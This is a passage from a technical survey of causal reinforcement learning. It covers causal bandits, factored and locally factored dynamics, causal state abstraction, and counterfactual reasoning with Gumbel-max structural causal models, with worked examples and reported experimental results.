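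One might expect that setting everything at once is at least safe, since more control should never hurt. A simplified version of one of Lee and Bareinboim's models shows that it can. The diagram is Z → X → Y, with a hidden common cause U of X and Y. All variables are 0 or 1, and U is a fair coin. Using "xor" for the operation that gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match, the model is

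X = Z xor U, and Y = X xor U.

The effects of U cancel out, so Y always equals Z as long as the learner leaves X alone:

| Hidden coin U | X after setting Z = 1 | Reward after setting Z = 1 | Reward after setting X = 1 | Reward after setting X = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Setting Z to 1 and leaving X alone yields a reward of 1 every time, while setting X to either value yields 0.5 on average. Setting both also yields 0.5 on average, because Z has no effect once X is fixed. A learner that always sets every variable can never do better than 0.5 on average, no matter how many trials it runs, because it never tries setting Z alone.

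For example, Z could be the destination a passenger gives a taxi driver, X the turn the driver takes, and U a road closure that only the driver can see. The passenger does best by naming the destination and leaving the turn to the driver. An intervention on X dictates the turn and so ignores what the driver knows, just as random assignment in the casino ignored the gambler's inclination.

### Finding the actions worth keeping

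The diagram alone does not show that setting Z is best. In another of Lee and Bareinboim's models with the same diagram, the reward is the sum of X, U and some noise. Setting X = 1 then gives an average of 2, while the best setting of Z gives only 1.5, because X is still 0 half the time. A learner that has only the diagram therefore has to try setting Z and setting X separately. It can rule out leaving both variables alone, which amounts to a random mixture of the settings of Z and so can't beat the better of them. It can also rule out setting both, which is the same as setting X.

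Two definitions make this general. A minimal intervention set is a group of variables with no redundant members, which means that no smaller part of the group gives the same expected reward in every model that fits the diagram. A possibly-optimal minimal intervention set is one that is strictly better than every other minimal set in at least one model that fits the diagram. For the chain Z → X → Y, what remains depends on where the hidden common causes are:

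| Variables with a hidden common cause | Actions that may be best |
|---|---|
| None | Set X |
| Z and Y | Set X, or do nothing |
| X and Y | Set X, or set Z |
| Both pairs | Set X, set Z, or do nothing |

The second row means that leaving a system alone can be the best policy. Suppose Z = 1 − U, X = Z and Y = X xor U. The reward Y is always 1 if nobody interferes, and 0.5 on average if someone sets X.

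Lee and Bareinboim prove that the learner can find every possibly-optimal set from the diagram. The learner considers only the reward and the variables that influence it, directly or indirectly. It starts a group with the reward, adds every variable linked to the group through two-headed arrows, adds everything those variables affect, and repeats until the group stops growing. The parents of this group that lie outside it form its border, which is always a possibly-optimal set. In the taxi example, the group is {X, Y} and its border is Z. To find the other sets, the learner removes the arrows into some of the variables, as if it had already set them, and repeats the procedure. With the arrows into X removed, the group is {Y} and its border is X. An efficient version of this search returns exactly the possibly-optimal sets.

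Setting all the parents of the reward is always a candidate, and it is the only one if no hidden factor links the reward to any of its causes. This matches the intuition that it is best to control variables close to the outcome.

### How much the pruning saves

Lee and Bareinboim ran two standard bandit algorithms on three simulated problems, each with four lists of actions. The table gives the average cumulative regret over 300 runs, with the number of actions in brackets. The first row is for a version of UCB and the other two are for Thompson sampling.

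| Problem | Possibly-optimal sets | Minimal sets | All subsets | All variables at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden confounders, 1,000 rounds | 3.0 (4) | 48.0 (49) | 72 (81) | 12 (16) |
| Z → X → Y with X and Y confounded, 1,000 rounds | 16.1 (4) | 21.4 (5) | 42.9 (9) | 272.1 (4) |
| Five variables, several hidden confounders, 10,000 rounds | 91.4 (16) | 472.4 (75) | 1,469.0 (243) | 2,784.8 (32) |

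In the last two problems, setting all the variables at once never gave the best action, so loss kept accumulating at a steady rate. A learner that tries every subset can find the best action, but it takes a long time. In the largest problem, the learner with the pruned list chose the best action 95% of the time by round 684. The learner with all 243 actions reached only 85% by round 10,000.

Compared with trying all subsets, pruning reduced regret by factors of 24, a little under 3, and 16, though Lee and Bareinboim describe the convergence as "orders of magnitude" faster. The reduction roughly follows the number of inferior actions that pruning removes. In the largest problem, pruning cuts the inferior actions from 242 to 15, a ratio of 16.1, which is also the ratio of the two regrets. A designer can therefore estimate the benefit from the diagram before running any trials. The benefit will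 be small if most actions survive pruning.

Pruning needs only the diagram, not the probabilities that importance weighting requires. It also works with any bandit algorithm, since it only shortens the list of arms. But the learner in these experiments still learned about each remaining action separately, without sharing evidence between them. The basic method also assumes that the learner can set any variable except the reward. *Structural Causal Bandits with Non-manipulable Variables* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2018) extends the framework to systems where some other variables cannot be set.

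### Actions that respond to what the agent sees

So far an action has meant fixing a variable at a value chosen in advance, but a doctor chooses a treatment after seeing test results. *The Minimal Search Space for Conditional Causal Bandits* (Simoes, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2025) studies actions of this kind, in which the learner picks one variable and a rule for setting it based on what it has observed by then. In one example, a doctor has three weeks to improve a patient's kidney function but can prescribe medication in only one of them. The doctor must choose the week and whether to target weight, blood pressure or blood flow to the kidneys.

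Simoes and colleagues assume that there are no hidden confounders. If the doctor could control several variables at once, it would be best to set all the parents of the outcome. If the doctor can control only one, an earlier variable that influences several parents may be a better choice than a single parent.

They prove that the variables worth testing are exactly the parents of the reward and every variable with paths to two different parents that share only their starting point. Suppose X₀ affects X₁, and X₁ affects both parents of the reward, A₁ and A₂. X₁ is worth testing because controlling it may produce a good combination of A₁ and A₂ that controlling either one alone could not. X₀ is not worth testing because it affects the reward only through X₁, so a suitable rule for X₁ can achieve anything that a rule for X₀ can. Their algorithm finds all the variables worth testing in time proportional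 to the size of the diagram.

How much this saves depends mostly on how densely connected the diagram is. In random diagrams with 500 variables, the share of the reward's direct and indirect causes that remained was:

| Average number of arrows per variable | Share still worth testing |
|---|---|
| 2 | 17% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 8 | 62% |
| 11 | 77% |

Pruning helped less in smaller diagrams. In diagrams of 20 variables with an average of five arrows per variable, 70% of the candidates remained. Published models of real systems tend to be sparse, and in some of the largest that Simoes and colleagues tried, pruning removed more than 90% of the candidates. They always chose the variable with the most direct and indirect causes as the reward. That choice gives pruning the most candidates to remove, so the benefit might be smaller for a more typical reward variable in the same models.

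They then ran a bandit algorithm on four of the published models, with and without pruning, and the pruned version converged faster on all four. Their measure of regret covers only which variable the learner chooses, not how well it sets that variable. The results therefore show that the learner finds the right variable to act on sooner, but not how much reward it gains overall.

### Several objectives at once

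Many decisions have more than one goal, such as a treatment's benefit and its safety. An action is then a poor choice if some alternative is at least as good on every goal and better on one. Elahi, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits*, point out that the alternatives should include random mixtures of actions. In one of their examples, with two rewards, the average results are:

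| Policy | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Set X = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set X = 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Set X = 0 a third of the time, otherwise X = 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Neither setting of X beats doing nothing on both rewards, but the mixture of the two does. Mixtures can also do better under a constraint. If the first reward must average at least 0.25, the best single action is to do nothing, which gives a second reward of 0.25. An even mixture of the two settings also meets the constraint and gives a second reward of 0.5.

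Elahi and colleagues prove which sets of variables can be optimal in this sense for some model that fits the diagram, with hidden confounders allowed. Their result corrects Bhatija and colleagues' 2025 criterion, which extends Lee and Bareinboim's border construction to several rewards. Bhatija and colleagues stated that their criterion picks out exactly the sets that can be optimal, but Elahi and colleagues give counterexamples in which it also keeps sets that can never be optimal. In one, it keeps the option of doing nothing, even though setting one variable leaves the first reward unchanged and, at the right value, does at least as well on the second. On two of their larger example diagrams, the correction reduces the list from five sets to two. The shorter lists led to lower regret in their simulations.

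The learner still has to discover which of the remaining actions a mixture of others can beat, since that depends on numbers the diagram does not contain. Elahi and colleagues' algorithm drops an action once confidence intervals show that some mixture of the others is better on every reward. In 50 runs of 25,000 rounds each on the example in the table, the algorithm dropped "do nothing" every time, after about 13,000 rounds on average. A version that compared actions only in pairs never dropped it and had almost twice the regret, 694 against 359.

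## Fewer trials in many-step problems whose parts act independently

In a bandit, a causal diagram lets a learner use one trial as evidence about several actions. In a Markov decision process, the learner must also learn how actions change the state, and the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables. A diagram helps if it shows that the environment consists of parts with separate mechanisms, because the learner can then study each part separately. Most of the methods in this section assume that the learner observes the full state, so they have no hidden confounder to correct for and aim only to reduce the number of trials.

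### Ten small tables instead of one large one

Suppose the state consists of ten variables, each 0 or 1, which gives 1,024 possible states. A full transition table has a row for each current state, with the probability of each next state. The probabilities in a row add up to 1, so each row has 1,023 free entries. Assumptions about the mechanisms shrink the table quickly:

| What the learner assumes | Numbers to learn for each action |
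|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,024 × 1,023 = 1,047,552 |
| Given the current state, the ten variables change independently | 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 |
| In addition, each variable depends on only two current variables | 10 × 4 = 40 |

In the last case, each variable has two parents, whose values can combine in four ways, and the learner needs one probability for each combination. A problem with this structure is called a factored Markov decision process.

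The saving in data is just as large. If all states are equally common, 10,240 trials of an action include each state only about ten times, far too few to estimate its 1,023 transition probabilities, but they include each combination of values of a variable's parents about 2,560 times. This saving applies only to learning the transitions. The agent still has to plan over 1,024 states, since the best action can depend on all ten variables.

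### Parts that interact only some of the time

Few environments split this cleanly. In a game of billiards, any ball can hit any other, so a diagram that holds for the whole game needs an arrow from every ball to every other. But at most moments the balls roll separately. In *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*, Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020) define a local causal model, which is the causal model restricted to a subset of states and actions, without the arrows that have no effect there. For example, the full diagram for a two-armed robot connects the arms because they can touch, but the local diagram for states in which they are far apart has two disconnected halves.

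Pitis and colleagues use local models to create extra training data from stored experience, a method they call counterfactual data augmentation, or CoDA. It works as follows:

1. Take two stored transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state.
2. For each one, work out which parts of the state and action influence which parts of the next state at that moment.
3. Pick a part that is separate from the rest in both transitions. Copy the first transition, but replace that part's starting state, action and next state with those from the second.
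4. Check the new state and action in the same way, and discard the result if the part would no longer be separate.
5. Calculate the reward and add the new transition to the replay memory, the store of past transitions from which the agent learns.

For example, suppose two balls roll along a line. In one transition, the red ball rolls from 1 to 2 and the blue ball from 5 to 6. In another, red rolls from 6 to 5 and blue from 9 to 8. Replacing blue's move in the first transition with its move in the second gives red from 1 to 2 and blue from 9 to 8, which is what would have happened if blue had started at 9. The opposite swap gives red from 6 to 5 and blue from 5 to 6, but the balls would have collided, so step 4 rejects it. The method requires knowing when the balls interact, but not a model of how they roll.

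### Why a million combinations are not a million observations

If n transitions each have m independent parts, those parts can be combined in n^m ways. A thousand transitions with two parts each therefore give up to 1,000² = 1,000,000 combinations. This count includes the original thousand and any combinations that the validity check later removes.

The learner has still seen each ball move only 1,000 times. Each recorded movement of the red ball appears in 1,000 of the combinations, but the copies add no information about how it rolls. If the red ball never crossed a rough patch on the table, the million transitions contain no data on how it rolls there. If its movements are partly random, the learner's estimate of them is as uncertain as before.

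The new information is about arrangements of the two balls together. A standard neural network takes the whole state as a single input and isn't built to treat the balls as independent. Without the extra data, it would have to learn from experience that the red ball rolls the same way wherever the blue one is. A model that already predicted each ball separately would learn nothing more about their movements from the new arrangements.

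The validity check can also accept false data. Pitis and colleagues imagine two rooms, one with an icy floor. The floor never changes within either room, so it appears not to affect how things move. Swapping floors between the rooms would pass the check but create examples such as normal walking on ice. The method is valid only if the separated parts also follow the same rules in both original transitions and in the new one.

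In the extra transitions, the swapped part also never touches anything, so collisions become a smaller share of the replay memory. Pitis and colleagues controlled this by setting the ratio of real to recombined data by hand.

### What recombination gained

The clearest results come from a version of the video game Pong with three parts, the ball and two paddles. The agent learned from a fixed set of transitions and could not collect more. Pitis and colleagues trained it on the recorded data alone, on the recorded data plus an equal amount from a learned simulator (model-based policy optimisation, or MBPO), and on the recorded data plus three recombined transitions for each recorded one. The table shows the average success rate over ten runs.

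| Recorded transitions | Recorded data only | With simulated data | With recombined data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 13.2% | 18.5% | 40.9% |
| 50,000 | 22.8% | 36.6% | 64.4% |
| 100,000 | 63.0% | 66.4% | 82.7% |
| 150,000 | 77.4% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| 250,000 | 78.2% | 77.9% | 87.8% |

With 50,000 transitions, recombination did about as well as doubling the recorded data. It helped most on small datasets, where it tripled the success rate. At 250,000 transitions, recording more data had nearly stopped helping, but recombination still raised the success rate by almost ten points. At most dataset sizes, adding five recombined transitions for each recorded one did slightly worse than adding three.

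Pitis and colleagues also tested agents that collected their own data. In one task, an agent had to move up to four colliding objects to target positions. Adding recombination to the TD3 algorithm enlarged its replay memory about eightfold and sped up learning. The version that got the true interactions from the simulator did best. A version that inferred them with a neural network also beat plain TD3, but that network had first been trained on about 42,000 transitions from a random policy. Using the same network to simulate new transitions worked poorly, which suggests that it is easier to predict whether objects will interact than what will happen when they do.

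On two simulated robot tasks, pushing an object and sliding two pucks, recombination roughly halved the experience needed compared with hindsight experience replay, which relabels failed attempts with the goal they happened to reach. Pitis and colleagues point out that hindsight experience replay is itself a case of recombination, because the goal doesn't affect the physics. For these tasks, they used a hand-written rule that objects more than 10 cm apart are independent, instead of learning when objects interact.

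A successor method, MoCoDA, uses a learned model to predict the next state for new combinations. Creager (2023), in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, reports a direct test of whether the factored structure matters. In a simulated navigation task, a locally factored model predicted better than the alternatives on every set of states except the one that matched the training data. In a harder task with boxes, a fully connected model had some success, but less than the factored one. Generating data with more evenly spread box positions greatly improved results with the factored model but did not help with the fully connected one.

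### Leaving out variables that don't matter

An agent can also use a diagram to ignore part of the state. Most learned models of an environment are dense, meaning they predict each variable from all the others. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot in a room with two doors and a clock. A dense model may use the clock to predict whether a door will open, and then fail at a time of day that was not in its training data.

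Their method, Causal Dynamics Learning (CDL), draws an arrow from variable i to the next value of variable j if leaving out i makes the prediction of j clearly worse. The measure is

E[log (P(next j | everything now) / P(next j | everything now except i))],

and the arrow stays if this exceeds a threshold. How far such tests can be trusted is a matter for a later section. CDL then keeps every variable that the agent can influence, along with any that affect those variables. It drops the rest, such as the clock.

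In simulated tests, dense models predicted about as well as CDL under training conditions. Outside those conditions, the dense models' accuracy fell by 60–90% in some of the more complex environments, while CDL's barely changed. In an environment where some variables had several parents, the accuracy of a method that lets each variable depend on only one other fell from 88.0% to 35.7%, while CDL scored 97.3% both inside and outside the training conditions. The benefit therefore depends on finding the right arrows as well as having few of them.

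But the changed conditions favoured CDL. Wang and colleagues gave extreme values to variables that had no effect on the ones being predicted, so the test measured whether a model ignores irrelevant inputs. With less extreme values, one dense model did about as well as CDL in the simpler environments. Wang and colleagues also tried a grid of objects of different weights in which every object could push or block the others. CDL correctly learned that all the objects depended on one another, so it had no advantage.

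CDL's choice of variables doesn't depend on the task, so it can drop variables the task needs and keep ones it doesn't. A self-driving car can't change a traffic light, so CDL would drop the light even though the car must obey it. If a robot had to lift one block, CDL would keep track of every block the robot could move. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore also learn which variables affect the reward. Their method, Causal Bisimulation Modeling (CBM), keeps those variables and everything that influences them, directly or indirectly. If the diagram is correct, the best policy for the reduced state gets as much reward as the best policy for the full one. CBM can reuse its model of the environment across tasks and has to relearn only the reward part.

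On five simulated robot tasks, CBM learned at least as fast as CDL and two other methods for reducing the state. On three, it came close to an agent that was given the relevant variables from the start. The hardest task was to drag a block within reach using a tool and then put the block in a container. After 40,000 episodes, an agent that used every variable had learned only to grasp the tool, while CBM learned much faster. On an easy walking task, almost every method did well. When Wang and colleagues replaced the irrelevant variables with random noise in two block tasks, CDL's success rate fell but CBM's did not.

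Two features of these experiments make the gains look larger than they might be elsewhere. In the two block tasks, the model had already trained on 2 million transitions. The learning curves don't include these transitions, and an agent using every variable doesn't need them. The extra training is easier to justify if the model serves many tasks. In all five tasks, Wang and colleagues had also added 40 variables with no connection to anything else in the state, so there were always variables to remove.

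### Exploring where actions have an effect

A robot arm that starts to learn by moving at random rarely touches anything, so most of its experience says nothing about how to handle objects. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, measure when the agent can influence an object. For object j in state s, the influence is

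C_j(s) = the average over actions a of D(P(next j | s, a) ‖ P(next j | s)),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the arm is out of reach, the object's next position has the same distribution whatever the arm does, and the influence is zero. In practice, a neural network learns these distributions and the method averages over randomly chosen actions. The measure describes the situation and not the chosen action. An arm next to an object has influence over it even if it moves away, because it could have pushed it.

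Seitzer and colleagues use this measure to give the agent a bonus for reaching situations in which it has influence, to replay transitions from those situations more often, and to favour exploratory actions with a large predicted effect. They report strong gains in data efficiency from all three on robotic manipulation tasks. The change to replay counteracts the side effect of CoDA, which fills the memory with moments when nothing is touching.

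They also tested how well different methods detect influence. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random situation with influence above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. On a task in which an arm picks up and places an object, their measure scored 0.97, while the neural-network approach that CoDA uses to infer interactions scored 0.46. The correct answers came from a rough rule about how far the arm can move in one step, but errors in the rule are unlikely to explain a gap this large. The result suggests that recombination could create a lot of false data in robot tasks unless someone supplies a rule like the 10 cm one.

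### How sparse are common benchmarks?

All this assumes that most variables don't affect most others, at least most of the time. Researchers had mainly tested that assumption in environments they built themselves, often with irrelevant objects added. In *Dynamic Sparsity*, Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025) tested it in eight widely used simulated robot tasks. They calculated from the simulator's equations how much each variable in the next state responds to a tiny change in each current variable. If the response was zero throughout a million steps, they counted the arrow between the two variables as missing.

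| Task | State variables | Possible arrows between state variables | Missing arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup | 8 | 64 | 0 |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| Finger, spinning an object | 6 | 36 | 0 |
| Finger, turning an object | 6 | 36 | 0 |
| Cheetah, running | 18 | 324 | 17 (5%) |
| Walker, running | 18 | 324 | 17 (5%) |
| Swimmer | 16 | 256 | 30 (12%) |
| Two-joint arm, reaching | 4 | 16 | 3 (19%) |

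In the example with ten variables and two parents each, 80% of the arrows are missing. The share was far lower in every task here, and each action affected every state variable. The true shares could be even lower, because the data came only from trained agents, which may never visit the states where some arrows matter.

This is a serious problem for methods that rely on one sparse diagram for the whole environment, such as CDL and CBM. CBM's five tasks included the cheetah and the walker, and its results on both were close to the best possible. But almost everything in those robots' bodies affects everything else, so much of what CBM had to remove there was probably the 40 extra variables.

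However, the measurements are less damaging than they first appear. Pandaram and colleagues counted any response above one part in a trillion as an arrow, but a useful model could ignore much larger effects. Most of their tasks also involve a single jointed body, in which force travels from joint to joint. A kitchen or warehouse contains more objects that can be physically separate.

The local version of the premise has more support. Many responses were zero for part of the time, often for several steps in a row. The finger and its object were more independent when they were not touching, as were the ball and cup when the string between them was slack. CoDA uses this structure, but it needs the state to split into separate groups, not just a few missing arrows. Such a split can happen with a ball and a cup but hardly with the legs of a running cheetah.

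Pandaram and colleagues also found that standard neural networks don't learn this structure by themselves. Even when the networks were trained on the true responses, their own responses had far too few zeros. Penalising all responses produced more zeros but worse predictions. Training on the true responses barely changed accuracy on test data like the training data. This fits CDL's results, in which the right structure helped mainly outside the training conditions.

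### World models without a fixed sparse diagram

Some newer work still treats objects separately but no longer assumes a sparse diagram. Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-JEPA*, cite the sparsity measurements as a reason for dropping that assumption. They also allow for hidden common causes, since video may not show everything that affects the objects. Their world model, a learned simulator that an agent uses for planning, summarises each video frame as a few vectors, roughly one per object. During training, they hide most of an object's history, which forces the model to infer it from the other objects and so learn how objects affect each other.

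They tested it on Push-T, in which a robot pushes a block into a target position. Four of the models they compared start from the same image features, so the comparison separates the effects of each change:

| World model | Input | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 196 image patches | 91.33% |
| DINO-WM with objects | Object vectors | 60.67% |
| Same objects, new prediction method | Object vectors | 76.00% |
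| Causal-JEPA, which also hides objects in training | Object vectors | 88.67% |

Splitting the scene into objects lowered success by about 31 points on its own. The new prediction method recovered half of that loss, and hiding objects recovered most of the rest. The final model was slightly less successful than the one using image patches, but its input was about 1% of the size and it planned more than eight times as fast (673 seconds against 5,763 for 50 attempts). This reduces computation, but the experiment does not show that the agent needs fewer trials.

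The number of hidden objects also needs tuning. On questions about what would have happened in a video if an object had been absent, hiding four of the seven object vectors raised accuracy from 47.7% to 68.8% with one image encoder. With another encoder, hiding four lowered accuracy from 41.1% to 34.1%, and hiding two worked best. Nam and colleagues say that "causal" in the name refers to stable predictive relationships, not proven causes. The training hides objects from the model but doesn't remove them from the scene, so it doesn't include interventions on the world.

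*Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes CausalDreamer, a world model for tasks in which actions take effect after random delays. CausalDreamer divides what the agent observes into nodes that exchange messages inside a neural network. It generally outperformed DreamerV3, a leading world-model method, and lost less performance when delays were added. The tasks come from the same suite as the eight that Pandaram and colleagues measured, so a sparse diagram is unlikely to explain the gain. After testing the model with components removed one at a time, Zhao and colleagues attribute the gain to the division into nodes and the messages between them.

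## Asking what another action would have done in the same episode

With a structural causal model, an agent can estimate how an episode that really happened would have gone under another action, whereas a world model generates a new episode each time the agent uses it. The athlete could not answer this kind of hindsight question from counts of past shots and goals. Researchers use the answers to create training data, to work out which actions contributed to a reward, and to evaluate a new policy using old records.

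### Infer, change, recompute

Suppose a courier can take one of two roads. The motorway takes 30 minutes plus a traffic delay U, and the ring road takes 28 minutes plus the same delay. One day the courier takes the motorway and needs 45 minutes. Pearl's procedure for working out how long the ring road would have taken has three steps:

1. Infer the noise from what happened. The trip took 15 minutes longer than the base time, so U = 15.
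2. Change the action from the motorway to the ring road.
3. Recompute the outcome with the same noise, which gives 28 + 15 = 43 minutes.

If the observed outcome does not determine the noise exactly, the first step gives a probability for each possible noise value, and the third step gives a probability for each possible outcome of the other action.

Keeping the noise fixed also makes it easier to see which action is better. For two outcomes A and B,

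Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

If the traffic delay has a standard deviation of 10 minutes and the courier compares the roads on separate days, the covariance is zero and the variance of the difference is 100 + 100 = 200. Estimating the 2-minute difference with a standard error of 1 minute then takes 200 pairs of trips. With the same day's traffic on both roads, the difference is exactly 2 minutes every time. If the ring road's travel time also varied independently with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, the variance would be 4 and four pairs would be enough. But this same-day comparison requires the courier to know already that traffic delays both roads equally.

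### Replaying real episodes

Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018) use the procedure in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* to get more realistic training data. Their task is a version of the puzzle game Sokoban, in which an agent has 50 steps to push three boxes onto three targets. At each step, every tile of the 10-by-10 grid has a 90% chance of looking empty, whatever it contains.

The hidden noise that counterfactually guided policy search infers is the starting layout. Layouts are hard to invent because they have to be solvable, and those that a neural network generated from scratch often weren't. A real episode gradually reveals its layout, since a tile has only about a 0.5% chance of looking empty at all 50 steps. The method infers the layout from a whole episode, simulates ten new attempts at it, and trains the agent mostly on the attempts that scored best. If the model is correct, using inferred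 layouts introduces no bias. The layout doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so layouts inferred from real episodes have the same distribution as layouts in general.

The method outperformed a version that invented its layouts and another that guessed them from the first observation alone. These comparisons isolate the value of hindsight, which here came from removing errors in the simulated data rather than from lower variance. The method also beat a standard learner without a model, but that result is weaker because Buesing and colleagues gave their method the true rules of the game. They also trained the network that infers layouts on the correct layouts, and used an expert policy to help generate attempts.

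### Giving credit to a single action

An agent can also use hindsight without simulating anything. In a common family of algorithms called policy gradients, the agent makes an action more or less likely in proportion to G − V(X), where G is the total reward that followed and V(X), the baseline, is the reward it expected in state X. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who plays football badly but wins because a teammate she has just met turns out to be excellent. The standard update reinforces Alice's mistakes. A baseline that included the teammate's skill would have predicted the win, leaving little credit for Alice's play.

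Their update therefore uses G − V(X, Φ), where Φ is information from the rest of the episode. If Φ is independent of the action given the state, the average update stays correct and the mean square of G − V(X, Φ) is never larger than that of G − V(X). If Φ reveals the action, subtracting the baseline can remove the action's effect. In the extreme case, the baseline equals G, so the whole return is treated as luck and the agent learns nothing. Mesnard and colleagues train one network to extract a Φ that predicts the reward and another to predict the action from Φ, and penalise the first whenever Φ improves the second's predictions.

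In one test, an agent can pick up a key, then collects ten apples, then earns 1 point for opening a door if it has the key. Each apple is worth 1 point in some episodes and 10 in others, so luck can change the total by 90 points. A standard actor-critic algorithm, which uses the ordinary baseline, needed about 3 billion steps to open the door 80% of the time, while the counterfactual method learned to do so quickly and consistently. In another test, which mixed several tasks in each episode, the counterfactual method solved both the high-reward and the low-reward tasks within 500 million steps, while actor-critic had not solved the low-reward ones after 2 billion.

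The counterfactual method has an advantage only when luck affects the rewards. When every apple was worth 1 point, both methods solved the task. In a simple bandit with almost no noise, the counterfactual method did worse than at higher noise levels, because Φ still carried some information about the action and the agent therefore treated part of its action's effect as luck.

### Outcomes for actions nobody took

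Lu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual-Based Data Augmentation*, learn the causal model itself from a fixed dataset. They assume that the next state is S′ = f(S, A, U), where U is noise independent of the state and action, and train a neural network to estimate f and the value of U in each recorded transition. They then feed in the same state and noise with a different action to generate an extra transition for training.

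They prove that the counterfactual outcome is identifiable if f always increases, or always decreases, with U. Suppose a patient's blood pressure after one drug is at the 70th percentile for patients in the same state who took it. If the patient had taken another drug, their blood pressure would have been at the 70th percentile for that drug. Every increasing f gives this answer, so it doesn't matter which one the network learns. The proof relies on percentiles, which rank single numbers, but the states in their experiments have 4 and 46 variables.

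Lu and colleagues trained their method on 50 to 250 recorded trials, each 20 steps long, of a noisy version of the cart-and-pole balancing task. It earned more reward than learning from the recorded trials alone, learning with three simpler simulators, or using three established algorithms, and its lead was largest on small datasets. The simpler simulators differed from the method both in how they modelled randomness and in whether they reused the noise, so the comparison doesn't show how much the counterfactual step contributed.

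Lu and colleagues also applied the method to hospital records of 15,656 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They write that the learned policy can increase survival time, but their only evidence is that its estimated value was higher than that of the physicians' policy. No patient received the recommended treatments, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't verify the policy's effect without a real-world trial.

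### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

The courier and Lu and colleagues both assume something about how noise enters the outcome. Even unlimited experiments may not be able to test such an assumption. Let X be a treatment, Y = 1 recovery, and U a fair coin, and compare two models:

| | Y = U | Y = X xor U |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate if everyone goes untreated (X = 0) | 50% | 50% |
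| Recovery rate if everyone gets treatment (X = 1) | 50% | 50% |
| An untreated patient did not recover, so U was | 0 | 0 |
| The same patient's outcome with treatment | No recovery | Recovery |

In the first model, the treatment does nothing. In the second, it cures everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and harms everyone who would otherwise have recovered. A trial of any size gives the same results under both, yet the models imply opposite answers about the untreated patient.

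With two outcomes, researchers often assume that a treatment that helps on average harms nobody. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, extend this to any number of outcomes with a condition they call counterfactual stability. Suppose outcome i happened, and let p and p′ be the probabilities under the actual and the alternative action. The outcome could have been j instead only if

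p′ⱼ / pⱼ > p′ᵢ / pᵢ,

which means that the alternative action must raise the probability of j by a larger factor than that of i. In the coin example, treatment changes neither probability, so the condition selects Y = U.

They then give a model that satisfies the condition. For each outcome j, it draws a random number gⱼ from a Gumbel distribution, a standard bell-like curve with a longer right tail, and the outcome is the j with the highest value of

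log pⱼ + gⱼ.

This method reproduces any given set of probabilities. To answer a counterfactual question, a program draws values of g that are consistent with what happened, replaces p with p′, and again picks the outcome with the highest value.

In an example by Oberst and Sontag, outcome 2 happened, and a different action would have changed the probabilities as follows:

| Outcome | Actual action | Alternative action |
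|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

One causal model that fits these numbers implies that outcome 3 would certainly have happened, and another implies outcome 4. Stability rules out outcome 3 because it became less likely while outcome 2 did not. Under the Gumbel-max model, outcome 2 would have happened again with probability 1/1.3, or about 77%, and outcome 4 would have happened otherwise.

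### The simulated sepsis study

Oberst and Sontag tested the method on 1,000 simulated sepsis patients. The simulated physician knew each patient's glucose level and whether they had diabetes, but the record given to the learner omitted both. The learner estimated a Markov decision process from this record and computed the best policy for that process. This policy was much worse than the physician's, but two standard evaluation methods rated it higher.

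The Gumbel-max counterfactuals were just as optimistic on average, as expected, because they come from the same faulty estimates. The choice of g affects only how the predicted gains are divided among patients. The counterfactuals were useful because they pointed to individual cases. About 10% of the patients died under the physician's treatment but, according to the model, would most likely have survived under the new policy. In one such case, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model didn't include glucose, so it predicted a quick discharge. A doctor with the full chart could notice this mistake. The study shows that counterfactuals can help people find errors in a model, but not that the individual predictions are right.

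### What the assumption costs

The Gumbel-max assumption excludes treatments that help some patients and harm others in equal measure, which doctors often want to know about. Other models also satisfy counterfactual stability. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) shows that Gumbel-max is the only one if we also assume, as in choice theory, that each option has a fixed score plus independent noise and the option with the highest total is chosen. That assumption is plausible for a shopper choosing between products, but less obviously so for a patient's blood pressure.

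The alternative is to calculate the range of probabilities that all compatible models allow. In the four-outcome example, outcomes 2, 3 and 4 could each have any probability from 0 to 1. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that such wide bounds are common and compound over many steps, and adds two assumptions to narrow them. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) also allows for error in the estimated transition probabilities.

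### When only the variance is at stake

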